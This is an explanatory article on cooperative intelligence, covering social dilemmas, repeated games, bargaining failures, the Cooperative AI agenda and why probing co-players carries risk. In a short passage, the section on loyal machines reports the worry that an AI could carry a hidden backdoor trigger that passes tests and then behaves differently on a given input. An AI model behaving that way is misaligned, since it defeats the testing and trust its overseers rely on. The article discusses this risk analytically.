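# Cooperative intelligence: how humans, machines and organisations can cooperate when their interests partly conflict

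## Situations where interests partly conflict

Cooperative intelligence is the ability to achieve mutual gains across a wide range of situations and co-players. A co-player is any other human, machine or organisation whose choices affect the outcome, and a mutual gain is a change that leaves every party better off than it would otherwise be. Most of the subject's vocabulary comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on what others choose. Game theorists call any such situation a "game", which has players, a set of options for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of options. The payoff is a number that represents how much the player values that result. Price wars and arms treaties are both games in this sense.

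Games differ in how far the players want the same thing. In chess, whatever improves White's prospects worsens Black's, so the players have nothing to bargain over and no reason to be honest about their plans. At the opposite extreme, what is good for one of two paramedics carrying a stretcher is good for the other, and their difficulties are practical, such as deciding who walks backwards down the stairs. In their research agenda *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) call these extremes pure conflicting interest and pure common interest. Mixed-motive situations lie between them, with interests that partly agree and partly conflict. For example, a buyer and a seller both want the sale to happen but disagree about the price.

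Most games mix common interest with conflict. Games with two players and two options each come in 144 distinct types if they are classified only by how each player ranks the four results, and Dafoe and colleagues point out that the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Adding a third player nearly always creates more common interest, since two of the three can usually gain by working together, if only against the third. Counting types of games doesn't show how often people meet each kind in life, though the same group believes that pure conflict is rare there too. Machine-learning researchers have nonetheless given pure conflict a good deal of attention. In a rough keyword count, 10–15% of the citations that machine-learning papers made to multi-agent work went to studies of pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics papers.

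### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Two strangers agree to swap goods by post. Each can send the goods (cooperate) or an empty box (defect), and neither knows what the other has done until the parcel arrives. The table gives the payoffs, with the row player's first in each cell.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **You defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other person sends the goods, you get 3 for sending yours and 4 for sending an empty box. If they send an empty box, you get 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting gets you 1 more in either case, so a player who cares only about these payoffs defects, and the other player, reasoning the same way, does too. They end with 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Each defection adds 1 to the defector's payoff and takes 3 from the other player's, so when both defect, each loses 2.

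Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. Both players would gain by going from 1 each to 3 each, but neither can make that move alone, and a player who tries ends up with 0.

Trust does not help here, at least in a single round, because a player who is certain that the other will cooperate still does better by defecting.

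### The Stag Hunt

Trust matters a great deal in the Stag Hunt, a game based on a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters can cooperate to bring down a stag, which neither can do alone. Either can defect by hunting hares instead. A hunter does fairly well as the only one hunting hares, but if both do it, they compete for the same hares.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
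| **You defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now the best reply to cooperation is cooperation, which yields 4 rather than 3, and the best reply to defection is defection, which yields 1 rather than 0. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both equilibria. Which option a hunter should take depends on the probability *p* that the other will cooperate.

- Cooperating yields 4 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so 4*p* on average.
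- Defecting yields 3 with probability *p* and 1 otherwise, so 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*.

Cooperating by hunting the stag has a higher expected payoff than defecting to hunt hares when 4*p* exceeds 1 + 2*p*, where *p* is the probability that the other hunter cooperates. This is true when *p* is more than one half. At 60%, cooperating yields 2.4 on average and defecting yields 2.2; at 40%, the averages are 1.6 and 1.8. Defecting also guarantees at least 1, while cooperating may yield nothing. Two cautious hunters can therefore keep hunting hares indefinitely, even though both would prefer the stag and neither would defect if they could rely on the other.

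With the payoffs above, a hunter's saying "stag" is, on its own, weak evidence that the hunter will chase it. A hunter who intends to go after hares would say "stag" too, because hunting hares yields 3 rather than 1 if the partner chases the stag. Dafoe and colleagues argue that the announcement is enough in their version of the game, where a hare hunter's payoff is the same whatever the partner does. There, a partner who believes the announcement will hunt the stag, and the speaker then does best by keeping to it.

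### More than two players

The public goods game resembles a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players. In one example, four neighbours each receive 10 units of money and can pay any part of it into a common pot. An organiser doubles the pot and shares it equally among all four, regardless of who paid. If everyone pays in all 10, the doubled pot is 80 and each gets 20. If nobody pays, each keeps 10. If one neighbour pays nothing while the other three pay in full, the doubled pot is 60 and each gets 15 from it, so the one who kept the 10 ends up with 25.

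Each unit paid into the pot returns only half a unit to the person who paid it, so someone who cares only about their own money does best by contributing nothing, whatever the others do. This game and the two-player ones above are social dilemmas, mixed-motive situations in which everyone does better if all cooperate, but each player has a reason not to. The number of players matters in practice because a player who stops cooperating in a two-player game hurts only the co-player, while a contributor who stops paying into the pot hurts the other contributors as much as the free-rider.

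### What repetition changes

People who deal with each other repeatedly can base each choice on earlier ones. The best-known such rule is tit for tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

Suppose that after each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma there is a 90% chance of another, which makes ten rounds on average. Against tit for tat, a player who always cooperates expects 3 per round, or 30 in all. A player who always defects gets 4 once and then 1 per round, about 13 in all. A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating gets about 21. With these payoffs, tit for tat remains a best reply to itself as long as the chance of another round is at least one in three. Below that, the expected loss from retaliation is smaller than the extra 1 gained by defecting now.

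The players must be uncertain when the game will end, though. If both know that round ten is the last, each has reason to defect in it, since nothing follows. Their choices in round nine then cannot affect round ten, so they defect in round nine as well, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Dafoe and colleagues add that this reasoning requires each player to know that the other knows the length, and so on for about as many steps as there are rounds, which is a demanding assumption to make about real people.

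Repetition does not remove the bad equilibrium either. The best reply to someone who always defects is still to defect. A tit-for-tat player who meets a constant defector gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 9 in all, while two constant defectors get 10 each. Together with the 30 and the 13 above, these totals form a Stag Hunt, in which each player does best by matching the other, and matching on tit for tat is much better than matching on defection. Tit for tat is now the better choice as soon as the chance that the co-player is also using it exceeds 1 in 18, instead of 1 in 2. The political scientist Robert Axelrod reached a similar conclusion about whole populations. In his summary on the *Complexity of Cooperation Web Site*, he says that a small cluster of reciprocators is enough for cooperation to emerge among egoists.

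Axelrod is better known for two computer tournaments that he ran around 1980. He invited people to submit programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and matched every program against every other. His payoffs differed slightly from those used here, with 5 for defecting on a cooperator. According to the survey *Evolutionary games on graphs*, the first tournament drew 14 entries and had games of 200 rounds. Tit for tat, which Anatol Rapoport had submitted, won. The second tournament had 63 strategies, and Axelrod hid the length of the games from entrants. Tit for tat won again. It could at best tie with each opponent, since it only copied the other side's moves, but it earned the most total points by settling into mutual cooperation with so many of them. Axelrod credited its success to its being nice (never the first to defect), quick to retaliate, forgiving, free of envy and simple.

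Tit for tat won Axelrod's second tournament partly through luck and more because of the programs it faced, so it is unclear how far that lesson applies elsewhere. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving 1980s code running again and replayed the tournament 25,000 times with fresh random numbers. Tit for tat came first in about 63% of the runs. A more elaborate relative by Otto Borufsen, which Axelrod had ranked third, won 31%. Many entrants knew how the first tournament had ended and wrote programs that would cooperate with tit for tat, and cooperative moves made up 75% of all play. When Knight and colleagues widened the field to 272 strategies, Borufsen's did best of the original 63, in sixteenth place. Eleven of the fifteen strategies above it had been trained by computer.

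Tit for tat also handles mistakes badly. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and they alternate between scoring 4 and 0. Each then averages 2 points per round instead of 3 until another accident occurs. With a 1% chance of flipping each move, the overall cooperation rate in the replayed tournament fell to 65%, and tit for tat dropped behind Borufsen's program, which has a routine for breaking out of this alternation. Reciprocity remains sound as a principle, but strict copying looks like a poor way to practise it where errors are common or the co-players are varied.

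### Why parties miss gains that are there to take

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the standard account of missed bargains. War destroys lives and wealth, so both sides would be better off agreeing beforehand to whatever settlement the fighting will produce. The political scientist James Fearon asks what stops rational leaders from doing that, and his answers apply well beyond war.

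**Private information.** Private information can prevent a settlement when the side that holds it has an incentive to misrepresent it. Without that incentive, the two sides could simply tell each other what they know. Fearon notes that research on pre-trial bargaining parallels his own analysis. Suppose a legal claim is worth 100, each side expects an even chance at trial, and a trial costs each of them 10. At trial, the claimant would expect to gain 40 and the defendant to lose 60, so any settlement between those amounts suits both. Now suppose the claimant privately knows that the chance of winning is 80%. Going to court is then worth 70 to the claimant, but the defendant still assumes even odds and will pay no more than 60. Telling the defendant that the case is strong achieves little, because a claimant with a weak case would say the same. They go to court, and each pays the cost of a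 trial.

**Lack of commitment.** Cooperation can fail even when everyone has full information, if the parties cannot make a commitment, a step that binds their later choices and that others can believe. Dafoe and colleagues describe a driver who is waiting for a parking space and blocking the cars behind. The driver would gladly let them pass if none of them took the space, and they would gladly promise not to. But once a car has drawn level with an empty space, its driver has an incentive to take it, so the waiting driver keeps blocking the queue. Cooperation fails in the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma for the same reason. If one player could bind themselves to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other would be choosing between a payoff of 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting.

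**Goods that cannot be divided.** Two flatmates move into a flat with a large bedroom and a small one, and splitting the large bedroom would help neither of them. Fearon accepts that indivisible goods could in principle cause conflict, but finds this the least convincing of his explanations because the parties can usually get round the problem. The flatmate in the large room can pay more rent, or they can swap after six months or toss a coin. Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. Both flatmates would prefer a coin toss to a long quarrel, so the remaining obstacle is that the loser may refuse to move into the small room.

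Allan Dafoe, in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says Powell extends the point to every failure of cooperation, because parties that could commit to obeying a judge would have no problem left. The argument is probably logically correct, but it is less useful as a diagnosis because different failures need different remedies. The litigants need a believable way to reveal what they know, and the drivers need something that makes them keep their promises.

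**Several workable arrangements.** Fearon's list leaves out a difficulty already seen in the Stag Hunt, which is that several arrangements may work and the parties have to settle on the same one. Driving on the left works if everyone does it, and so does driving on the right. Drivers have no secrets to keep, no wish to break the rule once others follow it, and nothing to divide, yet two drivers who pick different rules will collide. Habit often settles such matters before any law does. Agreement is harder when the workable arrangements favour different people. When two cars meet at a single-lane bridge, for example, each driver would like the other to reverse. The parties may then also disagree about which arrangement is fair.

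Reaching a good arrangement is also harder than keeping one. Dafoe and colleagues observe that people who already cooperate know from experience that it works, while people who want to start lack that experience. Two hunters who have chased hares for years, for example, have reason to expect each other to keep chasing hares.

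## What cooperative intelligence means

Some people are much better than others at getting past these obstacles. A good mediator can find terms that two hostile neighbours will both accept, and a good trader can strike deals in a town whose customs she has just learned. In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues called this ability cooperative intelligence and distinguished a narrow form from a general one. The narrow form solves a limited class of problems and fails when circumstances change. In their account, humans moved beyond it to a more general form that can handle problems as different as personal disputes, cross-border pollution and arms control. They wanted machines to have this form too, because machines would deal with more and more people, and with each other.

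They defined cooperation more exactly, as players taking a mutually beneficial set of actions when a worse set was possible. The standard is what economists call a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Two strangers who both post their goods have cooperated because they could have ended up with 1 each instead of 3. If no worse result had been possible, they would have had no opportunity to cooperate.

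In May 2021, Dafoe and five co-authors made the case to a wider audience in a commentary for *Nature*. According to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021), they called for a science that would give priority to cooperative intelligence, which they understood as the ability to promote mutually beneficial joint action. They also thought this ability was unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research. Dafoe has since softened that claim to one that is easier to defend. In his 80,000 Hours interview, he expects almost any way of developing AI to produce some cooperative skill, because the skill is useful for so many tasks, and argues only that early investment would produce more of it sooner.

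The commentary also announced a new charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation, with $15 million from a Swiss nonprofit, the Center on Emerging Risk Research. The funder is now called Macroscopic Ventures, according to the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation* entry, which lists grants, scholarships and workshops among the charity's planned activities. The foundation's stated aim is to back research that makes advanced AI better at cooperating, in ways that benefit everyone. Dafoe, a co-founder, says that building tests of cooperative skill has been an especially effective use of the foundation's effort, since a good test gives researchers something to compete at.

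### Four elements

Dafoe and colleagues organise the ability under four headings: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions.

Anna is happy to work on either of two research problems as long as Ben works on the same one. Ben strongly prefers one of them, malaria. If Anna knows this, she chooses malaria and both are pleased. If she doesn't, she may choose the other problem because she expects Ben to, and they end up working apart. Their interests don't conflict, so they fail to cooperate only because Anna doesn't understand what Ben wants. Such understanding need not be conscious. The strategy tit for tat contains no model of its opponent, but its design reflects a correct prediction that retaliation will deter many opponents, and it is simple enough for them to predict what it will do.

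Thinking more about the other side does not always lead to more cooperation, though. In some public goods experiments, people contributed more when they had to decide quickly. Dafoe and colleagues take this to suggest that most people cooperate by default and think of defecting only when they reflect.

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, communication between Washington and Moscow was dangerously slow. Diplomatic messages could take more than 12 hours to process, and the two governments set up a direct line afterwards. But a fast channel is of limited use if the receiver has reason to doubt the message, as is often the case when interests conflict. One remedy is a costly signal, an action that would be too hard to fake. A good grade in a hard course is better evidence of ability than a student's own claim, because a weaker student could make the same claim but would struggle to get the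 grade.

The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, an agreement among American states, is an example of commitment. A state that wants the national popular vote to decide presidential elections could give its electoral votes to the national winner, but if it does so alone, it may hand them to a candidate its own voters rejected. Each member of the compact promises its votes to the national winner only if enough other states do the same, which makes joining much safer. An unconditional promise to cooperate would not solve the Prisoner's Dilemma either, because the other player would still do better by defecting.

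Institutions are sets of rules that structure behaviour. They range from informal to formal and include conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on; norms, which are shared expectations that people uphold by how they react to one another; and laws. Suppose the strangers who swap goods by post use a marketplace that fines anyone who sends an empty box. Without the fine, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the other person does, so any fine above 1 makes it better to send the goods. With a fine of 2, defecting against a cooperator yields 2 instead of 4, and defecting against another defector yields −1 instead of 1. Cooperating still yields 3 and 0 respectively. Card refunds and consumer protection law reassure buyers and sellers in a similar way. Fearon has conjectured that designing institutions, and so changing the game, is harder and more important than playing a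 given game well.

A single person can have the first three skills, but an institution usually belongs to a group. The fined traders do well even if they are all poor judges of character. Any definition of cooperative intelligence must therefore specify whether it applies to an individual or a group.

### Teammates, co-players and groups

An earlier definition avoided most of the difficulties of conflicting interests. In *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2018) wanted a definition of social intelligence from which they could derive tests for people, animals and machines. They found older definitions, such as the ability to get along with others, too vague to measure. They define cooperative social intelligence as the ability to perform best in an environment where other agents share the same rewards.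 Members of a team receive identical rewards at every step, so when one robot footballer scores, the whole team is rewarded equally. They fixed the teams in advance because they doubted that agents with little social skill would form alliances unprompted.

Identical rewards make it easier to build a test, but they remove most of what makes cooperation hard. Teammates have no price to haggle over and nothing to gain from bluffing or breaking a promise. They only have to coordinate, for example by deciding who runs and who passes. The players in a Prisoner's Dilemma are not teammates by this definition, because one can get 4 while the other gets 0. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo accept that cooperation and competition often occur together and that rivals form temporary alliances, but their definition of cooperative ability does not cover an ordinary buyer and seller.

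Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, define cooperative intelligence without assuming shared rewards. They start from a well-known definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who describe intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. That definition treats other people as part of the environment. Smith and colleagues treat them separately, so an agent with cooperative intelligence must do well across a wide range of both environments and co-players. They count only goals that amount to mutual gains.

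Separating the two kinds of skill is useful because an agent can have one without the other. An agent that haggles well with a generous seller may fail with a stubborn one in the same market, and an agent that can handle stubborn people in a market may struggle when the same people are organising a strike. A tester who changes the market and the seller at the same time cannot tell which change caused a failure. Smith and colleagues used this scheme to design a 2024 contest for agents built on language models.

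Their definition still describes one agent at a time. For a group, Barfuss, Flack and colleagues, in *Collective cooperative intelligence* (2025), distinguish several abilities whose names are easy to confuse:

- Intelligence is the general ability, mainly of a single actor, to achieve a diverse set of goals.
- Collective intelligence is the intelligence of a group whose members are mostly simple, such as an ant colony.
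- Cooperative intelligence is the ability to achieve cooperation in a wide range of contexts.
- Collective cooperative intelligence is the ability of a group of intelligent decision-makers to act together to improve their common welfare.

A fishing village that agrees on catch limits and keeps to them has the last of these. Unlike ants, its members can each see the profit in a larger catch, and they hold back anyway. Individuals can be skilled at cooperating even when their group is not. A tit-for-tat player has much of the skill that cooperation needs, but when surrounded by constant defectors it earns slightly less than they do. Barfuss and colleagues list large numbers, varied people, a changing environment and the difficulty of the transition itself as reasons why groups fail, none of which need be the fault of any one member.

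### Skilled, nice and willing

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe says he wants a machine that negotiates a deal for him to represent his interests faithfully, not to be nice, so he rejects the everyday sense of "cooperative" as obliging. He wants to know whether such a delegate can bargain efficiently with one that is just as faithful to somebody else.

In the legal claim from the previous section, the claimant expects to gain 40 at trial and the defendant expects to lose 60, so any settlement between those amounts leaves both better off. Two hard-nosed delegates might settle at 57, which would leave the claimant 17 better off than at trial and the defendant 3 better off. Two gentler delegates might settle at 50, which would leave each side 10 better off. Either deal saves the full 20 that the trial would have cost. But if the claimant's delegate accepted 35 out of kindness, the claimant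 would be 5 worse off than at trial, so the deal would not be a mutual gain.

Hard bargaining also has a drawback, because a delegate who holds out for 65 will end up in court. To be both tough and efficient, a delegate has to judge how far the other side will go, which the other side has good reason to hide. Dafoe leaves open how well machines will manage this. As an alternative, he suggests a mediator that both parties trust with their goals and fallback options. He also points out that the pleasant manner of current chatbots is poor evidence either way, since they mostly serve one user at a time and people rarely use them to settle anything between two parties.

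Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo had made a similar distinction. They considered an agent that is open and generous but performs badly among others to be sociable but not socially intelligent. The Cooperative AI Foundation has a practical reason for the distinction. A machine that always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma gets 0 against anyone who defects, so few people would choose it to act for them. In its call for research proposals, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, the Foundation therefore asks for ways of behaving that produce mutual benefit even when some other parties are exploiters.

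The same document separates capability, which is what a system can do, from propensity, which is what it tends to do. Niceness is a propensity, and so are spite, vengefulness, a desire for influence over others and attachment to a particular idea of fairness. A diplomat who could broker a truce but prefers to see both sides suffer has the capability but not the propensity. Some propensities, such as readiness to punish, can help or harm depending on the setting. When two tit-for-tat players understand each other's moves, readiness to punish deters defection, but after an accident it leads them to retaliate in turn.

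The definitions above cover only ability. Tests mostly record behaviour, however, and a machine may fail to reach a deal because it lacks the ability to find one or because its goals do not favour one. More training in negotiation might help in the first case, but it could make a machine whose goal is to harm the other side more effective.

### Which partners, whose welfare and what share

When a definition refers to "a wide range" of co-players, someone has to choose the range, and that choice can reverse the ranking of strategies. The table shows the expected total scores of tit for tat and constant defection against three kinds of co-player in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with a 90% chance of another round. The last two columns average these scores over two different populations of co-players.

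| | Against tit for tat | Against constant cooperation | Against constant defection | Equal numbers of each | 60% constant cooperators, 20% each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat** | 30 | 30 | 9 | 23 | 25.8 |
| **Constant defection** | 13 | 40 | 10 | 21 | 28.6 |

Tit for tat earns the most when there are equal numbers of each kind of co-player. If most co-players always cooperate, constant defection earns the most, because it gets 40 from each of these cooperators.

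Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo define social intelligence as a weighted average of an agent's rewards over environments, positions within each environment and line-ups of other agents, and they require whoever builds the test to state the weights. A score is meaningful only relative to those weights. Giving more weight to able co-players is circular, since the tester must already know how socially intelligent they are. Hernández-Orallo and others had earlier proposed starting from any set of agents and repeatedly giving more weight to those that perform well. This procedure is definite, but it does not show that the resulting population resembles the one an agent will meet.

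Smith and colleagues instead choose co-players by hand, modelling them on common human behaviour such as naive altruism, stubbornness and conditional cooperation. They test each agent both as part of a majority and as a newcomer among others. They also use only situations where an agent can do well only by finding mutual gains, which is meant to rule out the kind of success that constant defection has in the last column. An agent that copes with all the behaviours on their list might still fail with a type of person nobody thought to include. A longer list would reduce this problem but probably not remove it.

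Even with the co-players fixed, comparing one party's welfare with another's is difficult, because a payoff measures how much a player values a result on that player's own scale. If you multiply your payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma by ten and leave the other player's alone, your choices stay the same. But mutual cooperation now totals 33, and your defecting on a cooperator totals 40, so anyone who judges results by the total should now prefer that you defect. Barfuss and colleagues judge groups by common welfare, which has the same problem if it means a sum. They note that researchers who train many learning agents together typically use total welfare. The sum is well defined in a simulation, where a programmer has set every reward, but it is much harder to justify among people.

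The Pareto standard of Dafoe and colleagues avoids the comparison, since it depends only on whether each party is better or worse off by its own judgment. They also mention a weaker standard, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, under which a change counts as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers. Moving from 1 each to 4 and 0 would pass this test if the payoffs were money, because the winner could pay the loser 1.5, leaving both with more than 1. But the standard doesn't require the winner to pay, so the loser may end up with 0.

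Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo cannot make a comparison within a team, because all its members receive the same reward. Smith and colleagues avoid this problem by deciding in advance which strategies count as cooperative in each scenario. They then score an agent by the proportion of players who adopt those strategies together. This is practical, but it relies on the designers' judgement of what cooperation looks like, and counting cooperators ignores how much each one gained.

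The gains may be very unequal. If the litigants settle at 41, the defendant is 19 better off than at trial and the claimant only 1 better off, but the deal is still a Pareto improvement. Dafoe and colleagues treat fairness mainly as something the parties may need in order to agree. States preparing for a pandemic, for example, have to divide the cost in a way that all of them find fair enough to accept, although their risks and ability to pay differ. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists attachment to a fairness concept as a propensity. Keeping fairness out of the definition of the ability seems reasonable, because people who disagree about what is fair can still agree that a deal beats no deal. But it means that an agent with high cooperative intelligence may leave its partners with almost none of the gains.

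### Why loyal machines may still fail to cooperate

Much AI safety research concerns alignment, which here means making a machine pursue what its user intends. Dafoe and colleagues call this a vertical problem, between a person and the machine that acts for them, and cooperation a horizontal one, between several parties whose wishes all count. Research on cooperation takes those wishes as given. When alignment succeeds completely, the user and the machine have a pure common interest, but the user's relations with everyone else are unchanged.

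If each of the two strangers in the postal swap has a perfectly loyal machine acting for them, both machines will send empty boxes, for the same reason that self-interested people would. More loyalty would not help the machines cooperate. They need a way to commit to the swap, or a rule that changes the payoffs. The Cooperative AI Foundation's introductory course, *What is Cooperative AI?*, accordingly lists the limits of alignment first among the things a student should be able to explain.

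In his interview, Dafoe describes real cases such as the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading set off a sudden sell-off that no trader intended. By his account, it briefly wiped trillions of dollars off share prices on paper. On online marketplaces, two sellers' programs have raised their prices in response to each other until a book was on sale for millions. A critic could blame bad alignment for both results, since the programs' owners would not have wanted them. But bad alignment does not explain the postal swap, where each machine does exactly what its user would want given what the other is doing, or Dafoe's largest example, in which rival great powers each have a powerful AI that faithfully serves them in their conflict.

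Dafoe also suggests that alignment may not even be necessary for a good outcome. If machines were reliable only within known limits, a globally coordinated humanity could agree to use them only within those limits. He admits that this is a strong claim, which he makes to motivate the case. It depends on people knowing where the limits are and on more coordination than the world has had so far. The claim that alignment is not enough needs neither assumption and is much better supported.

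Dafoe doubts what he calls the super-cooperative AGI (artificial general intelligence) hypothesis, that very capable machines might become so good at cooperating that they solve these problems by themselves. People can often read one another because they share a biology and much of a culture, and most want similar things. Machines may have stranger goals. For instance, most people would refuse an even bet between doubling their company's value and losing it all, but a machine that valued every extra pound equally would be indifferent.

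His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, points out that machines have advantages too. They can exchange far more information than people would have patience for, and anyone can test a copy of a program many times before trusting the original. But Wiblin also says a machine could have a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it behave completely differently when given a particular input. Dafoe agrees that such a trigger could be very hard to find, even for someone who can inspect the machine's inner workings. Good behaviour in many tests would then be a poor guide to what the machine will do when it receives that input.

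## Why learning how others behave requires risk

Suppose you have swapped parcels with the same stranger ten times, and both of you have sent an empty box every time. The stranger might always cheat, or might start sending goods soon after you did. You can't tell which from these exchanges, because the two possibilities differ only in what happens after you send something, and you never have. You won't find out as long as you keep sending empty boxes.

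To find out how a trading partner will behave, you have to send the goods at least once, knowing that you may get nothing back. This is a probe, a risky action that an agent takes partly to learn how a co-player responds.

### Beliefs that experience never corrects

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) describes a state in which every player does what is best given their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens. Their beliefs about what would happen if someone acted differently may be false. Since nobody acts differently, nobody sees evidence against these false beliefs, and the state can last however often the game repeats.

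In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, each player's strategy must be the best reply to what the others would really do. Suppose you always defect, and the stranger plays a suspicious version of tit for tat, which defects in the first round and then copies your previous move. With a 90% chance of another round each time, you both defect throughout and expect 10 points each. The stranger correctly believes that you always defect. You believe the same of the stranger, and every box you have received fits that belief, but you are wrong about what would follow if you sent the goods. If you always cooperated, you would get 0 in the first round and 3 in each later one, for an expected total of 27. You could gain 17 points by changing your strategy alone, so this is not a Nash equilibrium, but you cannot learn that from what you observe while you keep defecting.

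Levine and Fudenberg also gave conditions under which false beliefs of this kind make no difference to the outcome. *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium* (Kamada, 2010) disproved one of those claims with a counterexample, so false beliefs can matter in more cases than the original theorem implied.

*Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) calls such beliefs superstitions and finds them in economic policy too. The Lucas critique is the economist Robert Lucas's warning that people may change their behaviour when a government changes its policy, so forecasts based on how they behaved under the old policy may fail. A government that has never tried the new policy has not seen how people react to it.

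Machines that choose by predicting the results of their own actions can have the same problem. *Musings on Exploration*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that if such a machine is certain it won't take some action, very bad guesses about that action can persist. The post describes one design that addresses this by making the machine take any action it becomes sufficiently sure it won't take.

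### What an offer is worth

An offer of cooperation is worth more if the co-player is likely to return it and many rounds remain. Suppose the co-player uses ordinary tit for tat with probability *p* and otherwise always defects, and the game lasts *N* rounds. The calculation below ignores the temptation to defect in the last round.

- If you open with cooperation and then copy the co-player, you get 3*N* against tit for tat. Against a constant defector you get 0 once and then 1 per round, or *N* − 1.
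- If you always defect, you get 4 once and then 1 per round against tit for tat, or *N* + 3. Against a constant defector you get *N*.

Opening with cooperation therefore gains 2*N* − 3 if the co-player uses tit for tat and loses 1 if not. It has the higher expected payoff when *p*(2*N* − 3) exceeds 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* is more than 1/(2*N* − 2). This threshold is 50% for two rounds, the 1 in 18 (about 5.6%) found earlier for ten, and about 1% for fifty. In a single round, no probability is high enough. In the Stag Hunt, the same calculation gives a threshold of 1/(3*N* − 1), which falls from one half for a single round to about 3.4% for ten.

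Roman, Dennis and colleagues (2021) argue in *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation* that anyone who cooperates must be willing to lose something, because a co-player can always respond by defecting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only defection guarantees a payoff of 1 in every round, so a player who refuses all risk can never cooperate. They compare cooperation to an investment that often returns more than the investor put in, and a player can risk those returns on further offers to cooperate.

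Sometimes, though, you can learn about a co-player without taking that risk. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in round one whatever you do, while a constant defector defects. You could defect in round one, see what the other player did, and cooperate from then on only if they cooperated. The table compares this "wait and see" strategy with two others over ten rounds.

| | Against tit for tat | Against suspicious tit for tat | Against constant defection |
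|---|---|---|---|
| **Always defect** | 13 | 10 | 10 |
| **Wait and see** | 28 | 10 | 10 |
| **Cooperate twice, then copy** | 30 | 27 | 8 |

You lose 2 points by waiting if the other player uses tit for tat, because your first defection provokes retaliation, but you lose nothing if they always defect. If these were the only two possible strategies, you could safely learn everything you needed to know.

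Waiting for the co-player to cooperate first fails against suspicious tit for tat, which opens with a defection and looks just like constant defection until you cooperate. You have to cooperate in the first two rounds, because the co-player responds to your first move in round two, and you must choose your own round-two move before seeing that response. Cooperating twice loses 2 points against a constant defector and gains 17 against suspicious tit for tat. If the co-player is one or the other, cooperating twice raises your expected score when the chance of suspicious tit for tat is above 2 in 19, or about 10.5%.

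Experience of earlier games seems to affect people largely by changing their first move in the next one. In *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder simulated players who learned from experience only in this way. After the first move, they reacted only to the previous round. The model predicted how often people cooperated in new experimental data at least as well as more complicated models did. This result is consistent with people mostly learning whether it is worth cooperating in the first round, though a model can predict well without describing how people think.

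### Probes that do lasting damage

If a constant defector ignores your offer, you lose a point or two and can stop. Some other probes are impossible to take back.

Suppose you and a co-player have been cooperating, and you defect once to see whether they will tolerate it. The co-player may be using grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. In that case, you get 4 points instead of 3 in the round when you defect, but 1 instead of 3 in every later round. Over ten rounds, including the trial defection, you end up 17 points worse off.

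A trial defection benefits you only if the co-player would cooperate regardless, in which case you could defect in all ten rounds and gain 10 points at their expense. On selfish grounds, you should be at least 63% sure that you are facing such a person and not grim trigger before you try it. With only two rounds left, 33% would be enough. Having more rounds left therefore makes a trial defection less attractive, although it makes an offer of cooperation more so. The two kinds of co-player behave identically until somebody defects, so a sensible player may never find out which one they are facing.

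Testing how a partner behaves can do permanent harm even when neither of you wants to exploit the other. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) gives an example in which you score 2 when you and your partner choose the same one of two options, and 0 otherwise. The partner can also retreat to a safe option that gives you 1 whatever you do. Your partner has already settled on one of the two main options and will retreat for good if you ever choose the other. You can't tell which one it is before you move, so the best you can do is toss a coin. This gives you 1.5 per round on average instead of 2, because if you choose wrongly, your partner has already retreated by the time you find out.

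Loftin and Oliehoek accept that such an unforgiving partner may seem unrealistic among people trying to cooperate. But they think it reasonable to expect that someone might fall back on a safe choice if a new partner starts by doing something unexpected.

### Planning a probe

Carmel and Markovitch worked on programs that learn a model of their opponent in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems* (1997) reported that exploration could significantly improve such a program. In *How to explore your opponent's strategy (almost) optimally* (1998), they described a way to decide which explorations are worthwhile. The program keeps several models of the opponent, each with a probability, and rates each action by its long-run contribution to both payoff and knowledge of the opponent. In their experiments, this look-ahead method did better than other ways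 of exploring.

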